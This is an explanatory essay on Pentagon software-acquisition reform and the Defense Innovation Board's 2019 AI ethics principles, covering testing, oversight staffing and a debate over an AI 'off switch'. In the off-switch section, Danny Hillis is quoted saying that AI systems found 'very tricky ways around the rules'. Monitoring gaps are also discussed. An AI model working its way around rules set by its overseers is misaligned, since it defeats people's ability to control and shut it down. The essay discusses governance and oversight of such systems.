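The study called it a myth that American technology companies were unwilling to do national security work, and blamed the Pentagon for not giving them meaningful contracts. That was too strong, because in 2018 thousands of Google employees had protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a military AI program, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The study also named Palantir and SpaceX as the only venture-backed defense companies to have reached multibillion-dollar valuations since the Cold War.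 One of its authors, Stephens, had worked at Palantir and co-founded the defense start-up Anduril, so he had an interest in the Pentagon buying more from such firms.

Their complaint about contracts is somewhat less valid now. Steckler puts venture investment in defense technology at nearly $50 billion in 2025, up from $7 billion a year a decade earlier. He also warns that the successful newcomers have started buying up smaller companies, as the older contractors did.

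### Why earlier studies changed so little

McQuade and his colleagues acknowledged that little of this was new, and they listed reports going back to 1982. In 1987 a panel led by the computer scientist Fred Brooks concluded that the main problems with military software were managerial rather than technical. In 2000 another panel counted 134 recommendations from earlier studies and found that the Pentagon had carried out very few of them.

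The six authors gave three reasons. They found support for change among senior leaders and young technical staff, but not among the managers in between, who had built their careers on following the existing rules. Congress was reluctant to grant new freedoms when the Pentagon had not fully used the ones it had. The acquisition system had developed over decades to eliminate risk in long-lived hardware, and a large workforce had been trained to run it.

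This explains well why the earlier advice failed, but it also gives reason to doubt the new advice. If managers resist because a failed experiment can damage their careers, training them in modern methods won't be enough. McQuade and colleagues admitted that existing law already allowed much of what they wanted, but that using those powers took a lot of effort and put careers at risk. New laws could make the better route easier, but they wouldn't by themselves change who gets promoted.

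McQuade and his co-authors saw oversight as another major cause, but they left it unsolved. They found that as many as 17 other people or offices could intervene in a single software program. All of them could delay it, though most couldn't cancel it. "Ultimately, we cannot fix software without fixing oversight", they wrote, but they thought a fix was unlikely under the current culture.

They hoped this study would fare better because it was shorter and they had spent so long talking with the people who would have to act on it. Those were sensible steps, but neither changed anyone's incentives. They cited successes, such as the Air Force's Kessel Run software unit, which show that the Pentagon could produce good software quickly, but they called such groups exceptions that took enormous effort to sustain.

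### What the Pentagon adopted

Even so, the study had more visible results than most of its predecessors. Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, told the board in 2019 that the department would have separate processes for hardware and software, according to GovConWire's *McAleese and Associates*. Chappellet-Lanier (2019) reported in *DOD takes early steps in implementing software acquisition recommendations* that by July three senior officials were responsible for the study's four areas of work.

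Congress ordered a software acquisition pathway in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020, and the Pentagon issued permanent rules for it in October 2020. Programs on the pathway must show within a year of first committing funds that their software works for operational use. McQuade had suggested a very similar time limit in January 2018, although many others, including Schmidt, also favored deadlines. In March 2025 Hegseth made the pathway the preferred route for the department's software.

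Officials moved more cautiously on the budget. According to slides by Boleng (2019), who had directed the study's staff, Lord wanted "a software color of money", Pentagon slang for a separate category of funds. In May 2019 she described pilot projects that would each have one budget line and no extra money. Congress approved the first pilots for fiscal 2021. Pilots give selected programs more flexibility, but they are a much smaller change than the permanent category the study had recommended.

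Broader reforms followed in 2025 and 2026. The Pentagon abolished its formal system for setting joint military requirements, which the study had wanted to replace. It also replaced its program executive offices with portfolio acquisition executives, who each control a group of related programs. This resembles the study's proposal to manage software as a portfolio, but Steckler sees drawbacks in both changes. The old requirements system was slow, but companies could learn from it what the military needed. The new executives must also handle contracting, airworthiness and cybersecurity, which several teams used to share. He notes that the F-35 has had a central office since 2001 and still had more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth.

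In 2026 the department added a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive rules on testing, contracting and hiring unless a law requires them. An article in War on the Rocks, a defense publication, called the board's work "necessary, but insufficient", because the department also needs the staff and infrastructure to spread AI beyond a few early adopters.

Rule changes don't show that useful systems now arrive sooner, and the results on drones are mixed. The Pentagon launched the Replicator program in 2023 and promised thousands of drones within 18 to 24 months, but the program had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. Officials told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major reason, since the program relied on the military services' money and therefore on their existing contracts. Replicator shows that a deadline is not enough when other offices control the money. By contrast, SpektreWorks,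 a small company, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and its LUCAS attack drone was flying in combat less than a year later.

### Comparison with Carnegie's eight barriers

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, groups the obstacles to military AI into eight barriers, using autonomous drones as his main example.

| Steckler's barrier | Match in McQuade's remarks or the joint study |
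|---|---|
| Technical problems | Partial: McQuade stressed missing data, but not limits on onboard computing or power |
| Cultural inertia | Strong: the study described managers with little reason to change |
| Bureaucratic processes | Strong: this was the study's main subject |
| Political obstacles | Partial: the study covered Congress's control of money, but not lobbying to protect jobs |
| Industrial challenges | Little: factories and parts were outside the study's scope |
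| Testing and evaluation | Partial: the study wanted faster, automated tests |
| Integration into units | Little: the study wanted early contact with users, but said little about tactics |
| Human approval during missions | None: the study's "oversight" meant supervision of programs |

The two accounts differ partly because McQuade and his co-authors were writing about software, and a drone also needs motors and batteries. Steckler says software-only tools are simpler to build and scale. The accounts agree closely on culture and bureaucracy, although Steckler was writing seven years later and drew on interviews and his own service.

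One of Steckler's cases supports McQuade's preference for finding failures early. The Army spent more than a decade trying to pair Apache helicopters with an aging drone called the Shadow. The drone took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather the helicopters could handle, and some units left theirs behind when they deployed. An early trial with a firm deadline might have exposed these problems. But Steckler says the Army rewarded officers who persisted and reported success, so the trial might have produced another favorable report.

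Another case is harder to fit into McQuade's account. A defense official told Steckler that during the 2024 fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, a US warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update out of uncertainty about using it in combat. The update had reached the ship, so it counted as delivered by the study's main measure, speed of delivery, but the captain lacked the training and guidance to trust it.

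## What did he say about the limits and testing of military AI?

McQuade raised the limits of military AI a year before the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board to study them. In July 2017, soon after the vote on data, he said that autonomy in decision-making was a fairly common topic across the department. According to the board's minutes, he wanted the Science and Technology subcommittee to look at where autonomy could help in particular missions, and at its "moral, ethical, and chain of command implications". A commander is normally responsible for what subordinates decide, but it is less clear who is responsible when software makes the decision or steers a person toward it. The minutes don't record him taking a position on that.

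The Pentagon's request came in July 2018, and McQuade presented the result at Georgetown University on October 31, 2019.

### How the board arrived at its principles

The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the long paper behind the vote, describes two public listening sessions, three sessions with AI experts and two practical exercises with Pentagon staff. An informal working group that included officials from partner countries met 13 times. The board also interviewed more than 100 people, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019). C4ISRNET reported that the board tried out the principles in a classified setting, where a "red team" played the adversary. Press accounts say the effort took 15 months, counting from the request, while the paper mentions 12 months of consultation.

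McQuade's main argument for principles was that both the people who would use these systems and the public needed clarity. C4ISRNET and Defense Daily (2019) quote the sentence with slightly different wording, so even the press quotations from that day are approximate.

He also said AI needed its own principles because it could add to human judgment or replace it, which made it fundamentally different from "just another piece of technology". A public commenter, a Colonel Brown, asked "What makes AI different?", but members couldn't reply.

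McQuade said the board was building on the Pentagon's existing ethical standards, which included the law of war, international treaties and US military law. The board meant its principles to cover only new questions that AI raised, so they did not set rules on whom soldiers may attack. The board defined AI broadly, so that the principles covered the rule-based systems the Pentagon had used for decades as well as machine learning.

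### The five principles

The right-hand column applies each principle to a hypothetical program that spots military vehicles in drone video.

| Principle | What it asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgment and remain responsible for how the department develops, deploys and uses AI, and for the outcomes | An officer answers for acting on the program's alerts |
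| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people | Developers check whether the program mistakes farm vehicles for military ones |
| Traceable | Technical experts understand the system and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation | Engineers can find out which images it learned from |
| Reliable | The system has a well-defined domain of use, and testers check its safety, security and robustness there throughout its life | Testers approve it for deserts in daylight and check it again after each update |
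| Governable | The system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automatic control can shut it off | An operator can disconnect it when its alerts become erratic |

The second principle concerns "unintended bias" rather than fairness. Breaking Defense quoted McQuade as saying that the Pentagon often "should not be fair", although it must avoid unintended bias. Armed forces try to gain an unfair advantage over their enemies, and the vehicle program is supposed to treat enemy tanks differently from friendly ones. But if nearly all its training images came from one desert region, it might mistake tractors in a farming region for rocket launchers, and civilians could die because of this unintended bias.

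The distinction makes sense, and it also shows a gap in his 2017 argument for keeping all data. A huge archive can be as unrepresentative as a small one, so somebody has to check what is missing. The principle covers only unintended bias and leaves deliberate discrimination to existing law.

### The "off switch"

The fifth principle caused the most argument. Danny Hillis, a computer theorist on the board, said that AI systems can behave in ways that their designers find very hard to predict. CSET quotes him saying that systems he had tried to govern had discovered "very tricky ways around the rules". He wanted the board to state explicitly that a human must be able to deactivate any Pentagon AI system. Schmidt proposed wording that allowed for either human or automatic control, and the board passed the amended text unanimously. Hillis had joined remotely, and technical difficulties made the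 discussion challenging, according to the Defense Innovation Board's minutes.

McQuade told reporters afterward that the department needed a way to detect when a system was doing something it was not intended to do, and then deactivate it. He thought it was "probably not as relevant" whether a machine or a person did so.

An automatic control can react faster than a person, which matters in missile defense, for example. But McQuade's answer doesn't address part of Hillis's worry. If designers can't predict how a system will misbehave, they may also fail to program the automatic control to detect it. A person with enough time might notice a problem that nobody had defined beforehand.

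### Adoption and objections

The Secretary of Defense adopted AI ethics principles based on the board's in February 2020, four months after the vote. At the Austin meeting about a week later, Schmidt predicted that other countries would be judged against them.

The quick adoption is a good reply to the objection that the board could only give advice. McQuade had readily accepted that limit, saying that adopting any principles "needs to be the responsibility of the secretary". Carrying them out has taken much longer. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, reports that the deputy secretary reaffirmed the principles in 2021 and set out six "tenets" for applying them, under the name Responsible AI, and that the department published a plan with 64 pieces of work in 2022. By April 2026, 29 were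 still unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

Another objection is that the terms are vague. The board asked for "appropriate" judgment and an "appropriate" understanding of the technology, and a program manager could claim to have met either standard. The board replied in its paper that the principles would apply differently in different contexts and that one might sometimes override another. Some vagueness is hard to avoid in principles that cover both supply software and weapons, but it meant the Pentagon still had to write the actual requirements.

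The Pentagon seems to have done this unevenly. In the summer of 2025, GAO asked ten military services, commands and agencies about one AI project each. Four said that no requirements for their project matched the Responsible AI tenets. GAO cautioned that ten projects can't represent the whole department.

Some people object to any military use of AI, and no wording would satisfy them. McQuade acknowledged that the board had heard from "people who believe there is no ethical use of AI". The Google employees who protested against Project Maven had called it unacceptable to build technology for military surveillance with "potentially lethal outcomes". The board wrote in its paper that most systems combining AI and autonomy would probably not involve lethal force, but would help with tasks such as maintenance, medical aid and disaster relief. That is a fair point about AI in general, but it doesn't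 answer an objection to Maven. The Pentagon had asked the board how to use AI ethically, so people who opposed any use of it had little chance of changing the result.

### Testing

The fourth principle depends on test and evaluation. Testers usually check whether developers built a system to its specification (verification) and whether it does the job its users need (validation). They can read the rules that programmers wrote for ordinary software, but machine learning systems have no such rules, so testers rely much more on trying them out and counting the mistakes.

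To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, testers need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. Even then, the result holds only for conditions like the ones they tried. If developers update the system, its behavior may change, and testers have to repeat at least some of the tests.

That is in tension with the short release cycles McQuade wanted for software. In Austin he described the board's approach as "move quickly, do something, if it doesn't work, fix it", according to the Defense Innovation Board's transcript. He was talking about software reform, and the advice suits a maintenance app, whose users can report a fault and wait for the next version, but it is dangerous for a system that selects targets. His software study allowed for this by treating code such as jet-engine controls separately. Automated tests also help, but they catch only the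 kinds of failure that somebody thought to test for.

The official summary of the Austin meeting twice credits McQuade with previewing a project on AI testing, the second time in his own four-minute slot. The transcript contains no such preview. After the vote on software, Schmidt went straight to Kurt DelBene of Microsoft to discuss recruitment. Staff had probably planned the item and then left it in the summary. The summary is therefore evidence that the board intended to work on AI testing, but it doesn't show that McQuade spoke about it that day.

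McQuade spoke about testing AI systems at the online meeting on September 15, 2020, but only a paraphrase of his remarks survives. His clearest statement on the subject came in his later Harvard interview, where he complained that testing methods were developing too slowly.

### Do ethics and testing slow AI down?

The board argued in its 2019 paper that ethical principles would help the Pentagon adopt AI. It said troops and staff would be more willing to use systems they trusted, and universities and technology companies would be more willing to help build them. The Pentagon took up this argument in its 2022 plan, which presented Responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitancy and so speed adoption. McQuade's recorded claim was narrower. He said that users and the public needed clarity, but he did not promise in any surviving remark that principles would make anything faster.

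The best example in the board's favor is Steckler's anecdote about a warship captain who put off installing an AI update. Better testing and guidance might have got that software into use sooner, but this is only one case, and nobody seems to have measured the effect across the department.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 put much more weight on speed. It called for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing, set new deadlines, and directed the department to measure AI by its effect on missions. According to GAO, Responsible AI under the strategy means using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. GAO still describes Responsible AI as the way the Pentagon carries out its ethics principles, so the strategy seems to have reinterpreted those principles without repealing them.

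Some of the newer tools fit the principles poorly. The commercial models on GenAI.mil can do many tasks, such as drafting memos and summarizing reports, which makes it hard to specify the "well-defined domain of use" that the board wanted. The Pentagon could write rules on what staff may use the models for, but testers would still face an enormous range of possible requests.

In May 2026 Andrew Mapes of the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, described Agent Network, a project to put AI agents into command-and-control systems, according to Federal News Network. That makes McQuade's 2017 question about the chain of command more pressing. Mapes also described Ender's Foundry, a project to speed up simulation and testing with AI, so the department's push for speed includes some investment in testing.

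The offices that check AI have meanwhile struggled. Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that the CDAO's Responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the GAO audit, adds that one of the ten posts was for an AI ethicist. The council that coordinates this work across the department didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI.

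The Pentagon started AI projects despite the shortage of staff. It counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. But the count doesn't show how many of the projects work well or how much troops rely on them.

The audit also suggests that weak oversight can itself cause delay. Officials from four parts of the department said that during the council's lapse they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped with. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems. The Air Force said companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data or algorithms. That is a problem for the "traceable" principle, and faster buying won't solve it.

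Most of these findings are about the board's principles and the offices that apply them, and are little help in judging whether McQuade was right. One is relevant to his 2019 remark that it was essential to detect unintended behavior, which the department would have trouble doing without monitoring. When GAO asked whether anyone would continuously monitor a system's outputs after deployment, seven of the ten respondents said yes and three didn't know.

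Cuts at the Pentagon's weapons-testing office are less directly relevant, because they affect all weapons and McQuade complained about testing methods, not the number of testers. But they make his problem harder to solve. In 2025, the office had 173 weapons programs to oversee and lost much of its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganization streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some programs. Staff warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings.

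Ethics and testing also may not be the main cause of delay. Fortune (2026) reported on a Brookings analysis that attributed slow AI adoption across federal agencies to a shortage of skilled staff, a risk-averse culture, procurement and funding problems, and low public trust. Excessive review could be part of a risk-averse culture, but the other causes would remain if the Pentagon dropped its ethics principles, and public trust might fall further. Steckler also blames bureaucracy and culture, though he includes testing among the causes.

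GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and deal with the Responsible AI division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both, but CDAO officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was restructuring.
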